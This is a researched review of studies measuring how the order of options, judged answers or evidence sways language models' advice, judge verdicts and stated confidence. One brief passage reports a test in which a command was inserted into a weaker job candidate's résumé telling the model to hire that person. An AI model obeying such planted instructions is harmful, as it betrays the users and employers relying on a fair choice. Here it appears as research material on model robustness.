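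Moving one weak option is a less demanding test than shuffling all five, because the other four stay in the same relative order. The results show that a bad option gains little from a prominent place, but they don't measure how much order would affect a choice between two good options.

### What separates large effects from small ones

The closeness of the options explains much of the difference. Yin and colleagues chose options of similar quality, while Tang and colleagues made sure that one was better. Tang and colleagues also tested a wider gap by having GPT-4o choose between job candidates. Moving a weaker candidate left 99.5% of choices unchanged when the best candidate met one more criterion than the others, and 100% when the best met two more. The first figure left almost no room for improvement, so this test is weak evidence about whether a wider gap reduces order effects. The wider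 gap had a clearer effect when a weaker candidate's résumé contained an inserted command telling the model to hire that person. The share of unchanged choices then rose from 74.5% with the narrow gap to 100% with the wide one.

Weaker models tend to depend more on order. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) had six models recommend a car in response to car-buying questions from an online forum. They then showed each model its own recommendation beside a car that forum members had mentioned, in both orders and without saying where either came from. Instead of choosing one, the models could answer that the cars were equally suitable, that neither was suitable or that they needed more information.

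Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the six, chose whichever car came first in both presentations in 25.6% of trials. It stuck to its own recommendation in both orders 59.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% to 85.8% for the other five. The published counts also reveal how often the forum's car won in one order but not in the other:

| Model | Forum's car won in only one order |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% |
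| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.2% |
| Nemotron 49B | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% |

Among the four steadiest models, the more capable ones were no steadier. Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, did at least as well as two commercial models from 2026. Each model had already favoured one of the cars in these comparisons, so there were probably fewer close calls than there would be between two unfamiliar options.

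The answer format can change whether a model appears to have a primacy bias or a recency bias. Huang and Zhang found little effect in most of their models when they asked for the verdict a second time, but GPT-5 mini was an exception. On the same questions, it leaned towards the first-listed verdict by up to 15.8 points when it answered freely, but towards the last by up to 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no and by up to 12.9 points when it had to pick a lettered option.

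Tests that ask for a letter are harder to interpret, because moving an option usually changes its letter too. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on matching candidates to jobs, notes that on multiple-choice questions a model's full written answer is much more stable under reordering than its choice of label. Chatbots usually give advice in written answers, so flip rates from lettered tests may overstate how often that advice would change.

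No single experiment varies closeness, length, model and answer format together, so their relative importance is hard to judge. Results can differ widely even between two OpenAI models of the same generation. GPT-6 Luna, choosing among ten options on hard academic questions without writing out any reasoning, changed its answer on more than a quarter of them after a single shuffle. GPT-6 Astra, which reasons before it answers, showed no order effect in Huang and Zhang's checks on moral verdicts.

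## Experiments that swap the answers a model is judging

Developers often have one language model grade the work of others, because human graders are slow and expensive. The judge model typically reads a question and two answers, then picks the better one. The swap test runs this comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders. A judge that picks whichever answer comes first both times has flipped, because its verdict depended on the order of the answers rather than their content.

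The swap test goes back to 2023, when Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of questions for comparing chatbots. According to *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), they had the model judge each pair of answers in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as a tie.

### Flip rates in 2026

Earlier studies found that judges flipped on 25% to 50% of pairs, according to Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. Their own tests of 17 judges found lower rates for most models. They used MT-Bench, where the reference verdicts are human preferences, and JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. These are some of the flip rates:

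| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 9.9% | 17.3% |

Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so the rates could differ in normal use. But more reasoning does not always reduce flips. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B flipped more often with reasoning than without it, both on creative writing (21.3% against 16.0%) and on medical reviews (37.8% against 21.1%).

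Chen and colleagues used answers thousands of words long and found much higher flip rates than Norman and colleagues did. On creative writing, the rates ran from 10.6% for Kimi-K2.6 to 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5.2 flipped on 46.0% of the creative writing and 55.6% of the medical reviews. These tasks are also more subjective than JudgeBench, so length may not be the cause.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested four Qwen3 models and four MiniMax releases as judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons. The smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict on 32.0% of pairs when the answers were swapped, and the MiniMax models did so on 11.7% to 14.7%. The newest MiniMax release had the highest rate of the four, so upgrading a judge does not guarantee steadier verdicts.

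Across the eight judges, accuracy and flip rate had a correlation of −0.957. Flips limit accuracy, but that limit explains little of the pattern. The smallest Qwen3 model's 32% flip rate still allows an average accuracy of 84% over the two orders, but the model scored 46%. More likely, a judge that can't tell which answer is better both makes mistakes and is easily swayed by order.

Verdicts that flip when the answers are swapped are less reliable. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), which tests whether a judge's internal activations can predict a flip, compared the verdicts of four judges with reference answers. With the answers in one fixed order, the verdicts matched the reference on 47% to 51% of pairs that flipped and 60% to 69% of pairs that didn't, so even the stable verdicts were wrong at least 31% of the time.

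### Comparing summaries of the same article

Judges often change their verdict when two very similar answers are swapped. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian. Four judges then each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries. The summaries were kept to about a tenth of the article's length, because the judges otherwise tended to prefer the longer one. When the judges had to pick a winner, the share of verdicts that changed ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

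The favoured slot depended on the layout of the prompt. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first slot in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second slot in both orders on 1%. When the article came after the summaries, the model picked the first slot in both orders on 7% of pairs and the second on 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the slot next to the article.

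A judge can still strongly favor one position within a single test. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a different set of summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second slot in both orders on 794 pairs and the first slot in both orders on only one.

Zarei and colleagues also ran a same-order control, repeating identical requests for 50 of the articles. The table compares how often a verdict changed between two identical requests and between the two orders, with the article placed last and no ties allowed:

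| Judge | Changed, same order | Changed, answers swapped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45–47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 31–33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 42–46% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 21–26% |

Subtracting the first column from the second shows that order accounts for almost all of GPT-4o-mini's flips but less than half of GPT-OSS-120b's. A swap test without repeats would correctly show that GPT-OSS-120b is steadier, but would greatly overstate how much order affects it.

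A judge's verdicts can be repeatable and still depend on the order of the answers. Of the judges Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with 99.5% of its runs matching its usual verdict. It also had the highest flip rate, meaning that swapping the answers changed which one it preferred most often, because it kept choosing the same slot.

### Allowing ties

A judge that has to pick a winner will pick one even when it rates the answers almost equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models score each answer in pairs of good answers separately, out of 10. The scores within a pair differed by an average of 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. When the same judges had to choose between the answers 50 times, 13.6% of their verdicts went against the majority. The order of the answers varied at random between repeats, so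 this figure includes both order effects and chance.

Letting the judge answer "equal" seems an obvious solution, but it also changes what counts as a flip. Two verdicts on answers X and Y can now combine in four ways. The last two columns of this table show how often each happened when GPT-5-mini judged the Guardian summaries with the article placed first:

| Outcome | Example: X listed first | Example: Y listed first | Ties not allowed | Ties allowed |
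|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same winner | X | X | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| Strict reversal | X | Y | 27.1% | 12.8% |
| Tie in one order only | X | Equal | – | 26.4% |
| Stable tie | Equal | Equal | – | 12.6% |

A judge is consistent if it gives a tie in both orders. If it gives a tie in only one order, it is inconsistent, but it has not picked opposite winners.

Allowing ties cut the flip rate from 27.1% to 12.8% if only strict reversals count, but raised it to 39.2% if any change of verdict counts. Moving from a winner to a tie is half as large a change as moving from one winner to the other, and counting it as half a reversal gives a rate of 26.0%, almost the same as without ties. So in this case, allowing ties mostly replaced large changes with a greater number of small ones.

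Zarei and colleagues tested eight combinations of judge and layout. Allowing ties reduced strict reversals in seven of them but increased the total share of changed verdicts in six. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never answered "equal", but having the option raised its flip rate from 53% to 70% when the article came first. Merely mentioning ties in the instructions can therefore change how a judge chooses between the answers.

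Model judges may also fail to choose "no preference" when people would. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) offered three decision models that option. On 187 pairs of jokes where most human raters had preferred neither, the models chose it 19, 43 and 88 times. On 49 pairs of summaries where human raters had split, each model chose it once.

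These differences make published flip rates hard to compare. For example, MT-Bench allows ties, so Norman and colleagues' rates for it include changes between a winner and a tie, while the Guardian figures of 24% to 53% include only strict reversals.

### How the quality gap drives flips

Swapping the order of two answers changes the verdict more often when the answers are closer in quality. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) found that GPT-4's verdicts depended heavily on order when the answers' scores differed by no more than one point, but were fairly stable when the scores differed by three or more.

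Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, used 200 school texts that teachers had already compared for readability, so the gap in readability between two texts was measured independently of the models judging them. GPT-5.4-mini flipped on 34% of the pairs that the teachers' ratings placed closest together and on 4% of those furthest apart. The rates were 43% and 4% for Gemma-3-12B, and 91% and 54% for Gemma-3-4B, a smaller model.

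This fits the earlier account of paint colours and résumés, where a small bonus for position decides the choice only if the options are nearly equal. A pair with one right and one wrong answer is an easy choice for a judge that can spot the error, but close to a tie for one that can't. On JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the answer key 96% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 68% of the time. This difference may explain why Claude Opus 4.6 flipped less on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, while GPT-4o-mini flipped three times as often.

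Among the Guardian summaries, the pairs that flipped were barely more similar in meaning than the others, averaging 0.876 on a standard measure compared with 0.868. This does not necessarily contradict the point above, because two summaries can be similar in meaning and still differ in quality. Nearly all the pairs were also very similar, so their scores had little room to differ.

Brocai and Becker argue that flips on close pairs do little harm when the aim is to rank many texts. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength θ and sets the probability that text *i* beats text *j* at

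1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))

If the strengths differ by 0.2, the stronger text should win 55% of the time, so a verdict for the weaker text is weak evidence about the ranking. If they differ by 3, the stronger text should win 95% of the time, so a verdict for the weaker one is strong evidence that the judge made a mistake.

Gemma-3-4B changed its verdict on 78% of all pairs when the answers were swapped, and GPT-5.4-nano on 22%, yet the rankings built from their verdicts matched the teachers' ranking about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. A ranking uses many comparisons, which compensate for the unreliable ones, but a person who sees a single verdict on a close pair has no other comparisons to make up for an unreliable one.

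### Why randomising the order is not enough

Evaluators often put the answers in random order so that neither system benefits from its position. Suppose a judge compares systems X and Y on 100 questions. On 80 of them its verdict doesn't depend on order, with X winning 48 and Y winning 32. On the other 20 it picks whichever answer comes first. X then wins 68 questions if its answers always come first and 48 if they always come second. In random order it wins about 58.

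The total is now fair, but the 20 unstable verdicts are no more reliable. Each one depends on which answer came first, and you can't tell from a single verdict whether it is one of the 20.

*The Format is the Filter* (2026) shows the same thing for graded verdicts, which run from +2 if the first answer is much better to −2 if the second is. It treats each verdict as the sum of a preference between the answers and a bonus for the first slot. Suppose a judge prefers X by 0.5 and gives the first slot a bonus of 1.5. With X first, the verdict is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, meaning X is much better. With Y first, it is −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, meaning Y is slightly better. Neither verdict alone is enough to work out the judge's preference, but half the difference between them is 0.5, which equals the preference because the bonus cancels.

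A judge can look unbiased on average and still often change its preferred answer when the answers are swapped, even if their order isn't randomised. With the article placed last, GPT-OSS-120b picked the first slot both times on 11.3% of the Guardian pairs and the second slot both times on 12.3%. The first slot therefore won 49.5% of all verdicts, although the model changed its preferred answer on 24% of the pairs.

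In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges compared answers from a stronger model and a lighter one in ten identical runs. Some individual verdicts changed between runs, but the same model won overall every time, whichever position its answers were in.

### How far judging resembles advising

Order matters most when the candidates are closely matched, whether a model is judging answers or giving advice. People seldom ask for help when one option is obviously better, so how often a judge model changes its choice when close pairs are swapped is probably a better guide to advice than its average across a benchmark. If the benchmark includes many pairs with an obvious winner, the average could make the model look steadier than it would be for people seeking advice.

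But judging is easier than advising in some ways. A judge gets complete answers to compare, while an adviser asked to choose between two cars may get only their names and have to supply the merits of each. A judge also usually has a fixed criterion, while an adviser often has to guess whether the user cares more about price or comfort. These differences could make advice depend more on order than judging does, but none of these experiments gave one model both tasks with the same candidates.

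A judge's verdict can change with the order of the answers even when the criterion is fixed. Zarei and colleagues also had their judges write an analysis of each summary and then compare the summaries on one quality at a time, with ties allowed. The median share of verdicts that changed with order was 4% for fluency but 43% for informativeness, meaning how much of the article's important content a summary kept. In both orders, the judges mostly rated the summaries as equally fluent. To compare informativeness, they had to decide which facts mattered more, much as an adviser has to weigh one advantage against another.

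Judge tests may also overstate order effects in advice, because most of them label the answers with letters, like the multiple-choice tests described earlier. Agrawal and Mamidi varied position and label separately. For the decision model Clef Flash, moving a summary to the other slot made no measurable difference, but labelling it B instead of A made the model 8 percentage points more likely to choose it.

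## Experiments that reorder the evidence

An adviser considers facts, such as reviews of a car, a patient's test results or the documents a search returns, as well as options. Reordering only the facts keeps the options in place, so a change in the advice can't come from a preference for the letter A or for the first option listed.

The broadest test is FACET-PROBE, an audit Paruchuri and colleagues ran in May 2026 on 18 models that accept both images and text. Six are commercial, and anyone can download the other twelve.

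### Flip rates for five kinds of material

The audit reorders options as well as several kinds of evidence:

- *Options* in multiple-choice questions.
- *Passages*: three to six short extracts in a single list, for questions that usually require combining several of them.
- *Documents*: two to six complete documents, presented as ranked search results.
- *Images*: two to six images that accompany one question.
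- *Mixed material*: sequences of text, images, tables and charts, with up to 17 items.

Every model saw each question in the same six orders. Where fewer than six orders exist, as with two documents, the audit repeated some of them to make six calls. These are the flip rates for the commercial models and for the smallest and largest models in one open-weight family:

| Model | Options | Passages | Documents | Images | Mixed | Average |
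|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 11% | 13% | 8% | 10% | 25% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | 24% | 11% | 13% | 26% | 17% |
| Gemini-Flash 3 | 17% | 20% | 13% | 14% | 26% | 18% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 9% | 23% | 26% | 15% | 24% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 28% | 33% | 21% | 30% | 26% |
| ChatGPT 5.4-mini | 23% | 40% | 27% | 31% | 36% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 27% | 34% | 29% | 26% | 38% | 31% |
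| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 79% | 72% | 41% | 35% | 84% | 62% |
| All 18 models | 36% | 41% | 26% | 24% | 50% | 35% |

The averages for all 18 models range from 24% for images to 50% for mixed material. Gemini-Pro 3.1, the steadiest model overall, flips on 13.4% of questions.

More capable models flip less often, with a rank correlation of about −0.95 between estimated ability and flip rate across the 18 models. Some correlation is inevitable because Paruchuri and colleagues estimate ability from the same answers that produce the flip rates, and a model that flips on a question can't be right in every order. Larger size reduces flipping more in some model families than in others. The average flip rate halved between the smallest and largest Qwen3.5-VL models, but fell only from 42% to 39% between the InternVL3.5 models with 4 billion and 38 billion parameters.

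The columns are harder to compare than the rows. All six commercial models flipped more often when passages moved than when options did, but the audit scores the two differently. It checks which option the model chose, whereas for passages and documents it compares short written answers after standardising their format, so two names for the same city could count as a flip. Some passage questions may also have no answer in the passages shown, and a model that has to guess can easily guess differently the next time.

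For mixed material, a judge model classifies whether the six answers agree. Paruchuri and colleagues tested the judge on 181 questions with short known answers. For the two Gemini models, the judge's flip rates were 5 to 11 points higher than the rate of changes between right and wrong answers. Part of that gap comes from real flips between two wrong answers, which don't affect accuracy.

A high flip rate doesn't imply an equally large loss of accuracy. Across 26 combinations of Gemini model, material and question set, accuracy averaged 62.9% when the models saw one order per question. Choosing the order with hindsight could raise this to 67.4% or lower it to 58.0%.

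### What remains after subtracting chance

All these flip rates include changes that would have happened without any reordering. The audit's same-order control covers only the two Gemini models, at temperature zero, and only some of the question sets. This table gives its results for medical questions, starting with the example from earlier. The last column is the share of flips left after subtracting the rate for a single order:

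| Material | Model | Flips, six orders | Flips, one order six times | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence passages | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 20% | 11% | 45% |
| Evidence passages | Gemini-Flash 3 | 21% | 15% | 29% |
| Images | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 10% | 3% | 70% |
| Images | Gemini-Flash 3 | 14% | 10% | 29% |

For options in a difficult academic test, the share of flips left was 51% to 75%. Order therefore accounts for less than half of the flips on medical evidence, the material most like what an adviser uses. These shares are rough because a flip rate measured on 150 questions has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the 6-point excess for Gemini-Flash 3 on evidence passages could be chance.

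The control result for Gemini can't be extended to the other 16 models, which may be more or less repeatable. In a smaller check, each commercial model answered each item three times with the order unchanged. Claude Opus 4.7 gave inconsistent answers on 6% of items and ChatGPT 5.5 on 29%. If those figures held across the audit, chance would explain far more of ChatGPT 5.5's flips than of Claude's.

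Paruchuri and colleagues also took the majority answer from the three runs in each order, which should remove some of the random variation. All six models' flip rates stayed within 4 points of the original rates, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the flips. But taking the majority of three runs does little to reduce random variation when a model is evenly split between two answers.

Chance matters more at temperatures of 0.7 and above, which companies typically use for chatbots. At these temperatures, repeated runs with the same order disagreed almost as often as runs with different orders. On Paruchuri and colleagues' measure of this difference, the extra disagreement from reordering passages fell from about 5 points to about 1. Order may still influence the models just as much, with random variation hiding the effect.

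### Two tests with no reliable effect

The two Gemini models showed almost no order effect in two further tests. One test had them choose among tools, which are software functions a model can call. When the request clearly pointed to one tool, reordering the tools' descriptions changed none of 200 choices, and the models picked the right tool at least 96% of the time. But on harder requests, where they were right 77% to 78% of the time, the models changed their choice on 52% and 55% of requests.

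The other test reordered the worked examples that came before a question. This changed at most 0.5% of answers on school mathematics problems, but 32% to 54% on programming tasks. Paruchuri and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a mathematics problem has one right answer, while a programming task has several equally good solutions, and the examples may influence which one the model writes.

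Both contrasts match the results for paint colours and judge models, where order mattered most when the alternatives were close. In the programming case, a flip may do no harm, since both programs could work.

### Moving one finding among ten

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* tests whether earlier or later evidence has more influence, which flip rates don't show. It uses EDB-Bio, a benchmark of biological hypotheses. A typical hypothesis is that a particular drug reduces the activity of a particular gene in one type of cancer cell. The model reads the results of related experiments, then states the probability that an experiment it hasn't seen supports the hypothesis.

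The researchers tested two commercial models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, and the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They also trained three versions of Qwen3, called Ibis0, to give accurate probabilities. One reasons in writing before it answers, one answers immediately, and the third is a classifier, which produces a number directly instead of writing it.

The position test placed one finding that supported the hypothesis 1st, 4th, 7th or 10th in a list of ten. The other nine findings were neutral and stayed in the same order. The test used 768 hypotheses, divided equally among three fields of biology.

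In most experiments on order, a model gives an answer and may separately state its confidence. Here the reply is itself a probability, so the order effect *is* a change in stated confidence. (The classifier's number counts as computed confidence.) The table compares the model's belief when the finding came first with the average for the three later places. To show the size of each shift, the last column gives the belief with the finding first if the belief in the later places was 50%:

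| Model | Shift in decibans | 95% interval | Belief if 50% in later places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0 classifier | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3, reasoning | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 | 51.2% |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 | 48.4% |
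| Ibis0, reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 | 48.4% |

When the finding came first, it had more influence on the models in the top four rows and less on Claude Opus 5 and the reasoning version of Ibis0. GPT-5.6-Sol showed no clear effect. Every average shift is small, and a user would hardly notice a change from 50% to 48%.

As in Sarnoff's card task, small averages may hide larger individual shifts. The width of GPT-5.6-Sol's interval implies that its shifts on individual hypotheses had a standard deviation of about 3.7 decibans, compared with about 1.3 for Claude Opus 5. A shift of 3.7 decibans would move a belief from 50% to 70%. Some of that spread may be random variation between runs, and a few very large shifts could account for much of it.

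Comparing first place with the average of the others also misses some patterns. The Ibis0 model that answers immediately gave the finding as much extra weight in last place as in first, so comparing only those two places would have shown no effect.

Reasoning reduced the advantage of first place by about half a deciban in Qwen3 and in the matching pair of Ibis0 models. One published example of Ibis0's reasoning suggests a possible cause. The model began with the third and sixth of seven findings, the only two about the drug in question, and proposed a probability only near the end. A model that revisits findings in order of relevance should depend less on their original order. One example is weak support, though, and the explanation can't account for models that end up favouring later places.

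The Ibis0 classifier had the largest order effect of all the models in the study, even though it made the best forecasts by a standard score that rewards accurate probabilities.

The researchers also showed language models a supporting finding together with an equal and opposite one, in both orders. The belief-adjustment model predicts a recency effect in this case. But the researchers wanted to know whether the two findings had the same effect together as they did separately, so they averaged the results from the two orders, which removes any order effect.

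### Reversing a fixed set of clinical facts

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) measured how the order of facts affects the accuracy of medical diagnoses. For each of 100 cases, a model (DeepSeek V3.2, according to the paper's appendix) read the completed case without its diagnosis and ranked the six most useful facts. In separate requests, Ling then asked for a diagnosis from the patient's initial complaint plus the first fact, the first two facts, and so on up to all six. Overall, 70.3% of the diagnoses were right when the most useful fact came first, compared with 44.3% when the list was reversed.

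The 26-point gap is an average over six diagnoses, and most of it may not be an order effect, because only the sixth diagnosis uses the same facts in both versions. The first diagnosis uses the most useful fact in one version and the least useful in the other, so the model should do better in the version that starts with the most useful fact. Even if order made no difference once the model had all six facts, an average gap of about 31 points over the first five diagnoses would produce the same overall average.

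In one of Ling's cases, a 44-year-old woman had a long-standing lump on her shin, a harmless growth called a dermatofibroma. All six diagnoses were right when the most useful facts came first, but only the last three were right when the order was reversed. Average accuracy for the case fell from 100% to 50%, even though the diagnosis from the full set of facts was right both times.

The same case also seems to show a genuine order effect. In another part of the study, the model had to ask questions to gather facts, and it learned only three about this patient: shaving irritated the lump, it didn't hurt, and it was on the shin. The model's diagnosis was wrong when it received these facts in the order it had learned them, but right when they were first ranked by usefulness in a separate request.

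That reversal could still be due to chance. In a broader comparison of ten models, Ling repeated the diagnosis of complete cases, and 9.1% of the repeats switched between right and wrong, even at temperature zero. Across all 100 cases, ranking the facts the model had gathered raised average accuracy from 34.3% to 43.7%, but this gain doesn't separate the effect of order from that of useful facts arriving earlier.

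Someone who describes their symptoms gradually and stops at the first plausible diagnosis will get better advice if they mention the most informative symptom early. This doesn't show that the model would weigh the symptoms differently if it received a complete list in another order.

### Measurements that arrive one at a time

Comparing a language model with an order-independent method shows which changes the evidence itself can explain. *Elicitation Matters* makes this comparison in an optimisation task, where a language model sees a few measured points on an unknown curve and predicts the rest. The researchers revealed the same points with the most informative first, the least informative first, or in random order. They gave the same sequences to a Gaussian process, which ends in the same state whatever the order.

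After each new point, the researchers recorded the models' accuracy and a confidence score computed from output probabilities. The Gaussian process grew steadily more certain, while the language models' confidence fell at first and then recovered. Their confidence was lowest early on when the most informative points came first, and later when the least informative came first, so with the second ordering the models stayed confident for longer in predictions they had barely revised.

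The evidence can't explain the dip in the model's confidence. Each accurate measurement rules out some of the possible curves and adds none, so there is less to be unsure about after every point. Someone who saw only the model's confidence partway through would learn more about the order of the points than about how well those points settled the question.

In two other sequences, the researchers inserted a point that contradicted the rest. Accuracy fell abruptly and recovered least when the contradiction came late. This resembles the recency effect that the belief-adjustment model predicts for conflicting evidence. The researchers attribute the weaker recovery to having fewer sound measurements left to correct the error.

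Language models are also sensitive to recent information in the newsvendor problem, where a seller has to order stock before knowing how many customers will come. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave this problem to GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B over many rounds, with feedback. If demand varies at random around a known average, yesterday's sales are no better a guide to tomorrow's than last week's are. The models still tended to adjust their orders toward recent demand, and did so more strongly than people had in earlier experiments.

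This looks like recency, but a direct test would present the same sales figures in different orders. Liu and colleagues also examine the order in which a seller faces high-margin and low-margin products. In earlier experiments, people who started with low margins ordered stock cautiously and often kept doing so after margins rose. But this is an order of tasks rather than evidence, since each product requires a new decision.

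### Asch's adjectives

Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, repeated Asch's experiment on first impressions with three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each of 200 tests described two job candidates with the same six adjectives, three favourable and three unfavourable. One description began with the favourable adjectives and the other with the unfavourable ones.

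Hämäläinen also showed the models both candidates and asked which to interview. In 65.5% of tests, GPT-4o chose the candidate whose favourable adjectives were listed first, and in 31% it chose the other. Gemini chose each in 47.5%. Claude refused every time, on the grounds that the candidates had identical characteristics.

Hämäläinen then asked for a rating of each candidate from 1 to 5 in a separate prompt, so the models could no longer see that the descriptions matched:

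| Model | Equal ratings | Higher with favourable adjectives first | Higher with favourable adjectives last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 9.5% | 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39.5% | 1.5% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.5% | 5% | 17.5% |

All three models tended to rate candidates higher when the favourable adjectives came last, a recency effect and the opposite of what Asch found in people. The experiment has no same-order control to measure random variation, but chance alone should produce about as many differences in one direction as in the other, and Gemini's split 118 to 3 in favour of recency.

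When Claude saw the paired descriptions together, it pointed out that they were the same. When it saw them separately, it gave them different ratings in 22.5% of tests, usually favouring the one that ended well. This shows that a model can recognise that order is irrelevant and still be affected by it. The separate ratings are the better guide to advice, because people rarely describe the same candidate twice in one prompt.

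GPT-4o's preference switched from favourable adjectives first to favourable adjectives last between the two tests. The form of the question can determine whether a model appears to show primacy or recency, as with GPT-5 mini's moral verdicts.

### One prompt or several turns

The belief-adjustment model predicts primacy when people judge a short, simple series once at the end, and recency when they judge conflicting evidence item by item. Language models don't follow the first prediction consistently. In Hämäläinen's separate ratings, all three models judged a short, simple list once, and all showed recency. In the EDB-Bio test, also with a single judgment, some models favoured the first position and others favoured later positions. Classing the biological evidence as complex wouldn't make the theory fit the results, because it would then predict recency, which four of the seven results contradict.

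The second prediction has been tested less. The newsvendor models made a decision in each round and gave too much weight to recent demand, as predicted. Ling's growing lists of facts only resemble item-by-item judgment. Each diagnosis came from a fresh prompt that left out the previous diagnosis, so the model had no earlier opinion to adjust.

FACET-PROBE allows a rough comparison between evidence in one prompt and evidence spread over a conversation. Paruchuri and colleagues reordered the turns in two sets of artificial conversations, apparently built from the same two question collections as the passage test. The Gemini models flipped on 8.5% to 18.5% of these questions, compared with 13% and 20% when the passages came in a single list. Spreading the evidence over several turns did not clearly make order matter more. Other conversations produced flip rates of 50% to 85%, but those rates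 depended on judge models that often disagreed with each other.

Asking for an answer at every turn may affect models' answers more than dividing up the evidence does. When the six commercial models had to answer at three turns of one conversation, they gave at least two different answers in between 45% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 68% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of conversations. For Gemini-Pro 3.1 the share was 52%, compared with 13% when it answered the same prompt six times in separate conversations.

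Paruchuri and colleagues say the input is the same at all three turns, but their multi-turn test of stated confidence adds a new piece of evidence at each turn. If the three-turn conversations also added evidence, some of the changes were reasonable responses to new facts. The figures also give the number of changes but not their direction, so they can't show whether the latest evidence had the most influence.

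## Confidence that models state in words or numbers

A model's stated confidence barely changes when reordering the options changes its answer. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, with 1,502 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. The model saw each question with its options in four orders, so that the correct option appeared once in each position. It answered five times per order and gave a confidence from 1 to 100 each time.

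The model's confidence on a question varied between orders with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, after the researchers subtracted the variation expected by chance. Asking again in the same order produced a larger spread, 4.2 points. The 1.8 points cover all the questions, including the majority where the answer never changed. Even if all the variation between orders came from a tenth of the questions, the standard deviation among them would be only about 6 points.

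Xi and colleagues then sorted the questions by the model's most common answer in each order:

| Most common answer | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right in all four orders | 94% | 99% |
| Changes with the order | 85% | 42% |
| The same wrong answer in all four orders | 89% | 4% |

Stated confidence tracks order effects weakly across questions. It averages 4 to 9 points lower on questions where the answer depends on the order. A reader can't conclude much from a single reply at 85%, because the model states close to 90% for almost every answer.

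On the questions where order changed the answer, the model's stated confidence was 43 points too high. Its overall calibration error was only 8.5 points, because it was right, and justifiably confident, on most of the test.

Within a question, a model's stated confidence can stay the same while the probabilities it implies for the options change greatly, as with the blue and green recommendations at 90%. If Qwen3-14B states 85% confidence both before and after a shuffle but picks a different option, the implied probability of its original choice has fallen by at least 15 decibans. The EDB-Bio test of biological findings avoids this problem by asking for the probability of the same hypothesis in every order.

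### When a flat number is the right one

Stated confidence can be useful even if it doesn't change with the order of the options. Suppose option A is right, and a model picks A in half of all orders and option B in the other half. The model is right half the time, so it should state 50% confidence in either answer. Stating 50% in every order would make it well calibrated and would warn a user who saw only one reply. Qwen3-14B's stated confidence is a problem because it stays at 85%.

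Rewording an instruction, like reordering, can leave stated confidence almost unchanged. Xia and colleagues gave 11 models, most of them from 2024, ten versions of the same instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". On two of the question sets, one on science and one on general facts, the standard deviation of stated confidence across versions was only 1 or 2 points.

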